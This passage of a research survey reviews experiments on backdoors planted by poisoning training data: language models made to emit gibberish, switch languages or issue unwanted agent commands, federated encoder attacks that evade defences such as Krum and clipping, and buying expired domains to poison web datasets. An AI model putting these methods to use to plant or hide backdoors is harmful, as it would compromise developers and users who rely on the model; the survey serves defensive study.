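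Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, from its halfway point, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poison rate. Poisoning Pythia near the end of its training changed its scores on eight benchmarks by at most one point. At first, some strings that looked like the trigger also set off the backdoor, but a little more clean training largely corrected this, which made the backdoor harder to find by accident.

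### A backdoor that issues commands

Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and fairly harmless. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, using a backdoor meant to make agents issue an unwanted command. Agents here are models that write commands for a computer to carry out.

The experiments used models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text with a poison rate of 0.1%. Clean post-training followed, first with fine-tuning (half of it on command-line and coding examples), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. Each main poisoned run was repeated three times.

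One trigger was a rare string of unusual characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user might type without the attacker's help. Hu and colleagues compared poisoned documents that demonstrated the behaviour in example conversations with ones that stated the rule in ordinary prose. Stating the rule worked far better. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the demonstrations.

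The poison had little effect on ordinary use. Averaged over both triggers and both kinds of document, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on five benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. After post-training, the poisoned models issued the unwanted command in 0.0% of samples on ordinary test prompts and in at most 0.06% of samples on versions of the rare-string tasks without the trigger. Unpoisoned models never issued it.

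### One try or thirty-two

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. Hu and colleagues drew 32 answers to each prompt, and the 92.7% figure is the share of prompts for which at least one answer contained the unwanted command. It therefore differs from the attack success rate used for images, where each triggered input gets one answer. The paper's appendix also gives the share of single answers that contained the command. The table shows both measures after all post-training, in per cent, for documents that stated the rule.

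| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | Any of 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5 | 1.8 |

For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the single-try rate ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% across the three runs, so one triggered request has roughly an even chance of producing the unwanted command. An attacker who needs only one success among many users and requests would care more about the higher figure.

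The two measures together also show how the successes are spread. If every prompt had the same probability p of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)³².

For p = 1.8%, this is 44%. The measured figure for the rare string was only 10.5%, so the backdoor worked repeatedly on a few prompts and never worked on about 90% of them. More tries on the prompts where it never worked would probably produce few successes.

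Hu and colleagues tested the triggers on different tasks, which may explain part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where the unwanted command looks less out of place. For the rare string, they excluded requests to download or install anything. They also do not report testing the same setup requests with a different path, which would show more directly whether the company's name activates the backdoor.

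### Poison count against poison rate

For gibberish and language switching, the count predicts success much better than the rate does, as it did for CLIP above a minimum number of images. Souly and colleagues found the same in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k),

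where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned samples. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned samples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. The rate falls almost ninetyfold while the count hardly moves. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit equally well.

The number of poisoned samples needed varies between training runs, however. In similar experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 samples, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned samples with the largest training steps and 90 with the smallest. In the Pythia runs, putting many poisoned samples in one batch made each less effective, perhaps because a batch produces only one update.

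The unwanted-command backdoor fits the pattern less well. Hu and colleagues ran smaller tests with the rare string. They ran each test once, and in most of them they trained smaller models on less text.

| Model size (parameters) | Corpus (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Poison rate | Success in any of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
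| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

The same 50,000 documents gave very different results in the three models, and neither the poisoning rate nor model size explains the order of the results. Chance may explain much of the variation, since even at the full 0.1% rate, success in the three runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. With 250 documents, the attack failed at every model size.

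The number of documents is also an imperfect measure of how much poison an attack needs, because documents vary in length. Those in the command experiments averaged about 200 tokens, and those in the gibberish experiments about 1,680. As Anthropic points out, an attacker who can get one page into a corpus can make the page longer. The 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish contained about 420,000 tokens. In the command experiments, 2,500 documents contained slightly more, about 500,000 tokens, but made the agent issue the unwanted command on only 1.4% of prompts. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the intended behaviour, and the figure of 250 applies only to gibberish.

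Clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 number lists written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but each request for a list included the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, whose requests included other names or no name, the model responded in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% of the lists were poisoned and absent at 0% and 100%.

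The proposed explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples can't learn whether the task or the trigger causes the behaviour, whereas clean examples of the same task let it tell them apart. Clean data also strengthened a backdoor triggered by a white corner patch on handwritten digits. With 500 poisoned images, adding 9,000 clean ones raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. Pre-training corpora are already almost entirely clean, so adding more clean text may not strengthen an attack much. But a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could miss a backdoor.

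The poison rate still matters for clean performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pre-training text and measured the relative increase Δ in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They prove that a should normally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with ε, though their own measurements gave values that were not whole numbers. Their poison was general corruption at higher rates than backdoor attacks use, so applying the formula to backdoors is an extrapolation. If it does apply, and the attacker needs a fixed count, a tenfold larger corpus would cut the damage to clean performance by a factor of 10^a, or 100 if a is 2. The backdoor would work as before and become even harder to notice in ordinary tests.

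### What later training removes

The gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning and DPO, and the unwanted command also survived reinforcement learning. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the rate of at least one success in 32 tries was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% at the end of training. Right after pre-training, this rate averaged only 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the agent's conversation format. A developer who tests only the pre-trained model could therefore underestimate the backdoor, as with the image encoders whose backdoors appeared after fine-tuning.

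Later training removed or weakened other backdoors. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, clean safety training removed the harmful-request backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean DPO also deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, attack success fell almost to zero. Further pre-training on clean text weakened that backdoor only slowly.

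In these cases the later training taught the model to do the opposite of what the attacker wanted, by refusing harmful requests or answering in English. That may be part of why the backdoors disappeared. It can't be the whole explanation, because the agents were also trained to give correct commands, and their backdoor survived when the poisoned documents had stated the rule. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns such a rule as a fact about the world, which examples of good behaviour do not contradict. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), discussed by Zhang and colleagues, also found that safety training failed to remove some backdoors, although they had planted them by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. All this evidence depends on the later training being clean, which it may not be if outsiders take part in it.

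### Beyond 13 billion parameters

The largest model in these studies had 13 billion parameters, and that experiment tested only a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, without any post-training. Backdoors that make the model output an unwanted command have been tested only in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger and train on much more text.

It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. The unwanted command succeeded much more often as model size increased, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. However, they tested only three sizes, and the results for the smaller two overlapped between runs. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for leaking prompts, and the number of documents needed for gibberish hardly changed with size.

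Many frontier developers also add a phase between pre-training and post-training that gives more weight to high-quality text, and nobody knows how well a backdoor would survive it. The agent experiment used only 200 tasks for reinforcement learning. The command was a fixed string, so the result does not show that poisoning can plant behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as inserting a different subtle flaw into each program an agent edits.

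Zhang and colleagues propose that developers put harmless backdoors into their own large training runs at several poison rates, then check which backdoors still work in the finished model.

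## Experiments with many training participants

An attacker who joins federated or peer-to-peer training controls its own data and how it trains on that data, but the other participants' updates dilute the attacker's. Experiments in this setting test how much of a backdoor survives this dilution and whether anyone can identify the attacker.

### What averaging does to one update

In federated averaging, the server adds the average of K participants' updates, δ₁ to δ_K, to the current model G:

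G′ = G + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K) / K.

With 100 participants, each update makes up a hundredth of the average. To offset this, an attacker can send an update 100 times as large, take part in many rounds, or recruit accomplices.

Returning helps only if honest training does not erase the backdoor in between. Suppose a share m of the models in each round carries the backdoor at full strength, and honest training leaves a fraction r of the backdoor it finds in the shared model. If averaging the models also averages the backdoor's strength B, each round changes it to

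B′ = m + (1 − m) × r × B,

and B settles at m / (1 − (1 − m) × r):

| Attackers' share of each round | r = 1 | r = 0.99 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% |
| 20% | 100% | 96% | 71% |

Real networks do not average this neatly, but the sketch shows why a trigger that never appears in honest data is so useful to an attacker. Honest training does little to change the model's response to such a trigger, so r stays close to 1. With r = 1, a single attacker among 100 participants reaches half strength after 69 rounds.

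An attacker can also contribute only when the server picks one of its devices, and many servers pick only a few participants per round. If a server picks 100 out of a million phones, each phone takes part in about one round in 10,000, so an attacker needs 10,000 phones to contribute an average of one update per round.

### Early attacks

In *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2020) showed that one attacker could replace the shared model with its own by enlarging its update in a single round, and the backdoor worked immediately. In *BAGEL*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) later tried this on an image encoder, with attackers who multiplied their updates by 100 once every 100 rounds. Attack success jumped in each of those rounds, then fell gradually until the next one.

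The distributed backdoor attack of Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) splits a pixel pattern into pieces, and each of several attackers trains with only one piece. At test time, the attackers show the model the whole pattern. Xie and colleagues reported that this worked better than having every attacker train with the whole pattern.

In *EmInspector*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2024) found the reverse for encoders. With 10% of participants malicious, the whole pattern succeeded on 56.5% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and the split pattern on 16.6%. With 20% malicious, the success rates were almost equal (96.9% and 95.6%). Qian and colleagues suggest that attackers who share one trigger reinforce each other, and that a larger pattern is easier to learn.

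In *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), attackers mislabel natural but rare inputs, such as photographs of one airline's planes, instead of adding an artificial mark. Few honest participants have such inputs, so honest training does little to counteract the wrong labels.

### How many malicious participants are realistic

Some researchers objected that these attacks relied on assumptions too generous to the attacker. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues found that success depended largely on the share of malicious participants, and that limiting the size of updates and adding a little noise weakened the attacks without much harm to the model. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that researchers had assumed far more compromised devices than an attacker could plausibly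 control in a commercial deployment. They found that realistic deployments were highly robust even with simple defences that added little overhead.

In most of the experiments below, between 10% and 40% of participants are malicious. In a network of a million phones, that would mean 100,000 to 400,000 compromised devices.

However, Shejwalkar and colleagues studied availability poisoning, which has to make the model worse on ordinary inputs, so every honest update counteracts it. Honest updates do much less to counteract a backdoor with an unused trigger. The result is therefore good evidence about how many attackers to assume, but weaker evidence about how much harm a given number of backdoor attackers can do.

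The realistic share of malicious participants also depends on who is training. If five hospitals train a model together, one dishonest hospital is 20% of the participants, though the others know its identity and may have a contract with it. The share in a pre-training run that anyone can join lies somewhere in between. In Covenant-72B, one participant made up 5% of a full round, and an attacker with enough hardware might try to join several times. None of the experiments below tests a run that anyone can join.

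### Pre-training an encoder together

Federated pre-training of encoders is attractive because phones and hospitals hold many unlabeled images. Participants usually train their encoders by contrastive learning, and the server averages the encoders.

Qian and colleagues measured how attack success grows with the share of malicious participants. They simulated 25 participants with 2,000 unlabelled images each, and the server picked ten participants per round. The malicious participants used a loss like BadEncoder's and put the trigger on all their local images. They attacked for 30 rounds, starting when the encoder was nearly trained. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. STL-10 is a set of photographs, including 100,000 unlabelled ones, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

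| Malicious participants | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 56.5 | 54.2 | 16.0 |
| 20% | 96.9 | 99.5 | 75.3 |
| 30% | 99.8 | 100.0 | 96.5 |
| 40% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points. Attacks that began early in training also worked, but took longer. The steep rise between 10% and 20% suggests that results for one malicious participant in five are weak evidence about one in a hundred.

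Four other attacks on federated encoders have similarly high reported success rates. In all four, the attacker controls local training as well as local data. The table gives two results for each attack, in per cent, with an arrow from the pre-training data to the downstream task.

| Attack | Malicious | Data → task | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
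| BAGEL | 3 of 10 | STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 96.1 |
| BAGEL | 3 of 10 | STL-10 → German traffic signs | 88.7 | 88.3 | 95.8 |
| BADFSS | 1 of 5 | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 81.0 | 80.5 | 96.1 |
| BADFSS | 1 of 5 | Tiny-ImageNet → Tiny-ImageNet | 24.1 | 23.1 | 85.1 |
| IPBA | 1 of 5 | STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 85.2 | 87.2 | 99.9 |
| IPBA | 1 of 5 | CIFAR-10 → German traffic signs | 82.8 | 78.6 | 93.7 |
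| HPE | 1 of 5 | STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 84.8 | 84.9 | 99.0 |
| HPE | 1 of 5 | ImageNet-100 → CIFAR-100 | 79.6 | 78.8 | 93.8 |

In BAGEL, Huang and colleagues had each of three attackers pursue its own target class in a different downstream task. This worked better than having all three pursue all three targets. The attackers needed one reference picture per target, but they took part in every round and made ten passes over their data while honest participants made one. On a third task, classifying house numbers, the attack succeeded 90.4% of the time, but a clean encoder already put 30.9% of triggered pictures in the target class, so the backdoor explains only part of that figure.

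The attack's success also depended on the attackers' own data. When honest participants trained on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate on the CIFAR-10 task was 63.2% if the attackers used animal photographs from another source, and 95.9% if they used a shrunken copy of ImageNet, which is far larger and more varied.

*BADFSS* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used a poison rate of 1%. A participant who runs the training can make the trigger appear in only one of the two crops, whereas CorruptEncoder relies on chance for this. The attacker then trains the local encoder to attend to the same parts of clean pictures as the shared encoder, so that its update resembles the others. On CIFAR-10, this last step raised attack success from 78.1% to 96.1% and clean accuracy from 74.0% to 80.5%.

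The attack also worked when the attacker participated less often. Its success rate fell to 87.3% when the attacker participated in every fourth round and to 72.8% in every sixteenth. Enlarging the attacker's update raised the 72.8% to 85.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also report success above 80% with one attacker among 80 participants, but this setup is less like a real deployment than the number of participants suggests. The server averaged only eight updates per round and always included the attacker's. The attacker therefore supplied an eighth of every average, whereas random selection would have included it in about one round out of ten.

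*IPBA* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaced the visible patch with a faint change to the whole image. Faint triggers from work on labelled images mostly failed in its tests; WaNet, for instance, succeeded 4% to 15% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore designed their trigger to differ from the random alterations used in training, as in the invisible attack on centrally trained encoders. Without that requirement, the success rate in one test fell from 99.9% to 42.3%.

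Changes in clean accuracy in these experiments ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 7.5. The largest gain was in house-number recognition, and there is no obvious reason a backdoor would cause it, so differences of a point or two between runs are weak evidence that a backdoor helps or harms clean accuracy.

*HPE* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents the same group's next attack, which is designed to persist after the attackers stop. The attacker keeps its model within a fixed distance of the shared one and concentrates its changes on parameters that training on clean data rarely alters. This is a way to bring r in the sketch above close to 1. The attack's success rate was 99.4% when the attackers stopped and 96.1% after 100 rounds of honest training. Over the same period, the success rate of the attack from *EmInspector* fell from 95.8% to 58.7%.

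Published success rates depend heavily on the downstream task. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained and tested BADFSS on the same dataset. When Wang and colleagues used different datasets for pre-training and testing in the *IPBA* experiments, BADFSS had a success rate of only 42% to 70%. These comparisons come from groups that were presenting a rival attack and had less reason to tune the older one.

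### Poisoned data without control of training

Someone who controls only a web page could still poison a federated encoder if honest participants download the page. Qian and colleagues tested this by adding the trigger to every truck picture that some participants held, then letting them train normally. The attack had little effect. They attribute this to random crops only sometimes creating the right link between trigger and truck, and to the link differing between participants, so that averaging cancels much of it.

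Zhang and colleagues obtained higher success rates. With one of five participants holding poisoned data, three data-only attacks succeeded 29% to 59% of the time across four datasets. CorruptEncoder was the most successful of the three. These rates are well above chance, particularly on CIFAR-100, where random guessing would put 1% of triggered pictures in the target class. BADFSS, in which the attacker controls training, succeeded 85% to 99.6% of the time in the same tests.

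The two groups used different triggers and numbers of participants, and Qian and colleagues did not test CorruptEncoder. Together, the two sets of results suggest that averaging weakens poisoned data considerably but not always enough to make it harmless. They also mean that the headline rates for federated attacks are very weak evidence about poisoned web pages.

### Limiting the size of updates

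A server that sees each update can refuse to let any one of them count too much. Norm clipping shrinks an update δ whose length exceeds a limit C:

δ → δ × min(1, C / ‖δ‖).

With 100 participants, an attacker can then move the shared model by at most C/100 per round. This prevents an attacker from moving the model far with one enormous update, but an attacker who participates in 100 rounds can still move it by C in total if nothing counteracts the changes.

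Huang and colleagues found this pattern with clipping and added noise. The defence worked against attackers who enlarged their updates once, but not against those who sent ordinary-sized updates in every round. Clipping thus mainly makes an attack harder by forcing the attacker to keep taking part.

### Averages that resist outliers

Other defences replace the average with a rule that ignores extreme values. Suppose three of ten participants want to raise one parameter by 1 and the other seven want to leave it alone. Averaging raises the parameter by 0.3, taking the median leaves it unchanged, and a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values raises it by 1/6.

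The median looks safe here only because the honest participants agree exactly, whereas in practice their updates vary. Suppose many honest participants send normally distributed values for a parameter, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and 30% of all participants are attackers who send exactly σ. The average moves by 0.3σ. The median moves to the point m where 0.7 × Φ(m/σ) = 0.5, with Φ the cumulative standard normal distribution. This gives m ≈ 0.57σ, almost twice as far. Attackers who agree with each other and stay inside the honest spread can therefore have more influence on the median, which is meant to exclude them, than on the average.

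Qian and colleagues tested seven existing defences on federated encoders. In these tests, 20% of participants were malicious and used one shared trigger. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Defence | What the server does | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Keeps only the model closest to the others | 100 | 100 | 100.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops extreme values of each parameter | 99.5 | 99.3 | 97.7 |
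| FLTrust | Favours updates similar to its own | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to participants who keep sending similar updates | 100 | 100 | 86.6 |
| FLAME | Clips updates and adds noise | 99.4 | 92.9 | 94.3 |
| RFLBAT | Groups the models and drops suspicious groups | 99.8 | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| FLARE | Drops models with outlying embeddings | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| EmInspector | Drops models with unusually typical embeddings | 17.7 | 8.8 | 0.2 |

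None of the seven defenses gave useful protection. Krum may even have helped the attackers, because it keeps only one model per round, and when that model is malicious, no honest update dilutes the backdoor. Qian and colleagues attribute the general failure to the part of the attackers' loss that holds clean embeddings in place, which keeps the backdoored models very close to honest ones.

Qian and colleagues' FoolsGold result conflicts with that of Huang and colleagues, who found that FoolsGold kept attack success low when all attackers pursued the same targets. It failed in Huang and colleagues' tests only when each attacker had its own target, which made the malicious updates look different from one another. Qian and colleagues' attackers shared a target, but they also trained honestly for one of ten passes per round to make detection harder. That may explain some of the difference, though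 neither group tested it.

### Comparing what the models see

EmInspector, the defence in the last row, is based on the observation that attackers' encoders give more similar embeddings for the same picture than honest participants' encoders do. Honest encoders differ somewhat because they are trained on different data and random crops. The attackers all train theirs towards the same target while keeping them close to the shared encoder. Their embeddings therefore cluster in the middle of the honest ones, where a search for outliers will miss them.

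The server shows every submitted encoder the same set of unlabelled pictures. For each picture x it computes how much encoder i agrees with all the others:

d_i(x) = Σ_{j ≠ i} cos( f_i(x), f_j(x) ).

An encoder gets one point if d_i(x) is at least as large as both the mean and the median over all encoders, and loses one point otherwise. The server discards every encoder whose total is positive.

In an invented example, two of ten encoders are malicious. Honest pairs have a similarity of 0.80, mixed pairs 0.85, and the malicious pair 0.95. Each honest encoder scores 7 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.85 = 7.30, and each malicious one scores 8 × 0.85 + 0.95 = 7.75. The mean score is 7.39 and the median is 7.30, so only the malicious encoders gain a point.

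With 100 pictures, EmInspector caught every malicious participant at every share from 10% to 40%. Ten pictures were enough on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But it also discarded honest participants, especially when there was little to find:

| Malicious participants | Honest participants discarded |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 30% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 0% |

The rule compares encoders with one another, so some will always look more typical than the rest, and the server cannot conclude from a discarded update that an attack is under way. In the run without attackers, discarding updates lowered clean accuracy from 71.1% to 70.6%, which seems a small loss. If the server knows roughly how many attackers to expect, it can set a better threshold. In a test with 10% malicious participants, doing so reduced the share of honest participants discarded from 20% to zero.

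Qian and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. Giving each attacker a different reference picture, or a different clean encoder to imitate, did not help them evade it. Changing the loss function made the attack itself fail. They did not test attackers who deliberately make their embeddings less typical on clean pictures, which is the more obvious way to evade the defence. Wang and colleagues report in *HPE* that their attack kept a high success rate against six aggregation defences, including EmInspector.

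### Honest participants who look like attackers

A backdoor update teaches the model an association that is absent from other participants' data, but so does an update from a hospital that treats a rare disease or a phone whose owner writes in a minority language. If only one participant in ten has useful information about a rare case, taking the median of each parameter excludes that information just as it excludes a lone attacker's update. A server that receives only parameter updates cannot distinguish one trained on unusual patients from one trained on scans with a trigger patch in the corner.

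Defences differ in which honest participants they penalise. Krum and the trimmed mean penalise those with unusual data, while FoolsGold penalises those with similar data because it treats repeated similarity as a sign of collusion. Judging by its design, the honest encoders that EmInspector discards should mostly be those close to the consensus. A strict setting therefore does more harm when participants' data vary, which is often the reason for training together. It also still allows attacks like *Attack of the Tails*, whose malicious data are rare and natural.

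Varied data can also hinder the attacker. Huang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often when participants held different mixtures of classes. On CIFAR-10, for example, the success rate fell from 96.1% to 91.2%. Very uneven data can also harm the shared model so much that both the backdoor and the model's ordinary predictions fail.

### When nobody can see the updates

All the defences described so far need to examine individual updates. But an update can reveal private training data, so many designs hide it even from the server. In secure aggregation, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to their update and the other subtracts. If Anna's update for one parameter is 2, Ben's is 5 and their random number is 40, the server receives 42 and −35. It can add these to get the correct sum, 7, but can't work out either update.

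*Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes such updates as invisible to the server by design. The server therefore cannot calculate a median, run Krum or compare embeddings, and if it finds a backdoor in the combined model, it cannot tell who planted it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already made this point about their own attack.

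The server can still enforce clipping if participants attach a cryptographic proof that each hidden update is no longer than C, though this requires extra computation. It could also add up updates in small groups and compare the groups, but this gives up some privacy and makes malicious updates harder to detect than if the server saw each one. Clipping is the defence most compatible with secrecy, but patient attackers got past it in the *BAGEL* experiments.

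### Training without a server

In peer-to-peer training, each node averages its model with those of its neighbours, so an attacker's influence depends on the shape of the network. In a fully connected network of ten nodes, one attacker supplies a tenth of every average. On a ring, where each node has two neighbours, the attacker supplies a third of each neighbour's average. But after four rounds, its influence on a node four steps away is (1/3)⁴, or 1.2%, and honest training at each step may reduce it further.

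*Towards Distributed Backdoor Attacks with Network Detection in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied the split-trigger attack to this setting and found that its success depended on the attackers' positions in the network. Attackers usually cannot choose their position.

*CACTUS* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) is the broadest recent test. Its triggers are natural events, such as a cough during a recording of the word "stop" or sunglasses on a face with black hair. Every training sample keeps its correct label, so the data are clean-label. The attacker also measures how the cough shifts the embedding of "stop" recordings, adds the same shift to the embeddings of other words, and trains the classifier to give the wrong answer, "stop", for these shifted embeddings. Someone who only supplied recordings could not do this, because it requires changing the training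 itself.

Feng and Stiller ran 20 rounds under nine aggregation rules in a fully connected network of ten nodes, three of them malicious. Average attack success was 51.2% for speech, 71.1% for short texts, 25.7% for measurements of computer activity and 20.3% for face images. Clean accuracy on speech fell by 0.1 points.

The average success rate for speech is far from the rate under any single rule, because the attack succeeded 85% to 96% of the time under five of the nine rules, including plain averaging and the median, and at most 2% of the time under the other four, including Krum. Krum was less effective in other tests. On the text task, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time under Krum. On faces, Krum held CACTUS to 2.6%, but an older attack that changes only selected layers succeeded 72.2% of the time. A defender would have to know both the task and the attack to choose the right rule.

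Attackers face a similar problem. When Feng and Stiller limited the size of the malicious updates to get past Krum, the attack's success rate rose from 0.5% to 34.1% under Krum but fell to 0.7% or less under each of the other eight rules.

The speech experiments also show how much the set-up matters. These are averages over the nine rules, in per cent:

| Set-up | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 10 nodes, 10% malicious | 1.1 |
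| 10 nodes, 30% malicious | 51.2 |
| 10 nodes, 50% malicious | 81.6 |
| 10 nodes on a ring, 30% malicious | 15.2 |
| 10 nodes with very uneven data, 30% malicious | 11.3 |
| 20 nodes, 30% malicious | 33.7 |
| 50 nodes, 30% malicious | 6.0 |

One malicious node in ten achieved almost nothing in 20 rounds, which supports doubts about the usual assumptions. A longer run might have given a different answer, because under plain averaging with three attackers, success rose from 3.7% after five rounds to 31.4% after ten and 95.4% after twenty. Success also does not always fall in larger networks. On the computer-activity data, which needed a much smaller model, average success with 50 nodes was 30.1%, slightly higher than with ten. Biswas and colleagues found that a single malicious node training language-model adapters could affect nodes that had seen no poisoned data, which is another reason not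 to treat 1.1% as typical.

Each node in a decentralized network has to defend itself, and it has access only to its neighbours' models. Pan and Tang (2026) propose that nodes actively test these models with private inputs, since attackers can design backdoors to pass the usual passive checks. Keeping the inputs private makes it harder for an attacker to prepare for them.

### Holding only part of the model

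In pipeline parallelism, an attacker can be the only participant holding a group of layers, so no other copies dilute its changes. Ersoy and colleagues tested this on a language model with 1 billion parameters, split into four parts, while the participants fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker, who held the second part, had prepared a harmful change to its layers in advance and added it in small portions during training, which barely affected the loss on ordinary data. Without the attack, the fine-tuned model gave safe answers to about 80% of harmful requests. The attack reduced this to 6% when requests contained the trigger word, and after further safety training the backdoor still worked on about 60% of the requests. The attacker needed to know the starting model and which layers it would hold. Pre-training starts from random parameters, so an attacker could not prepare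 the change in the same way, and nobody has yet shown that such an attack works there.

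## Measurements of how training data is collected

In the experiments described so far, the researchers put the poisoned samples into the training data themselves, but a real attacker would first have to find a way to get them there. Carlini and colleagues measured how hard that would be for datasets gathered from the web, without poisoning any.

In split-view poisoning, someone changes the content at a web address after the maintainer of a dataset distributed as a list of URLs has viewed it, so a later user downloads different content from what the maintainer saw. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a page shortly before a scheduled snapshot, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if moderators soon remove it from the live page.

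### Buying part of a dataset

Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. Every later download of the dataset then fetches the new owner's content, so the new owner doesn't need to know when someone will download it.

Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten image datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out domains held by squatters, who register them to resell, because buying those is often slow and expensive. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy.

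The text of their paper gives the buyable share as 0.02% to 0.79% of the images. A table in the later version gives lower figures for the same ten datasets, 0.01% to 0.61%, possibly because it uses 2023 data. The table below shows eight of the ten, with the number of images calculated from the rounded percentages. The buyable shares and download counts are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Number of images | Downloads per month |
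|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,400 | – |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 | 7 |
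| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 | 15 |

Older datasets have a larger share of expired domains, but an attacker with $1,000 can buy domains that host far more images in the big recent datasets. If an attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned samples, as the experiments on CLIP and on language models suggest, the largest datasets may be the cheapest to poison.

For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled about 40,000 of the images in LAION-400M, or 0.01%. Carlini and Terzis had backdoored CLIP at that poison rate.

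A dataset can be vulnerable as soon as it is released. When COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some domains expired during that time.

### Who still downloads the images

Buying domains would achieve little if everyone already had a copy of the images, so Carlini and colleagues checked whether people were still downloading them. They bought six domains from each dataset, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. For twelve months from August 2022, they logged every request and answered each one with a "not found" error.

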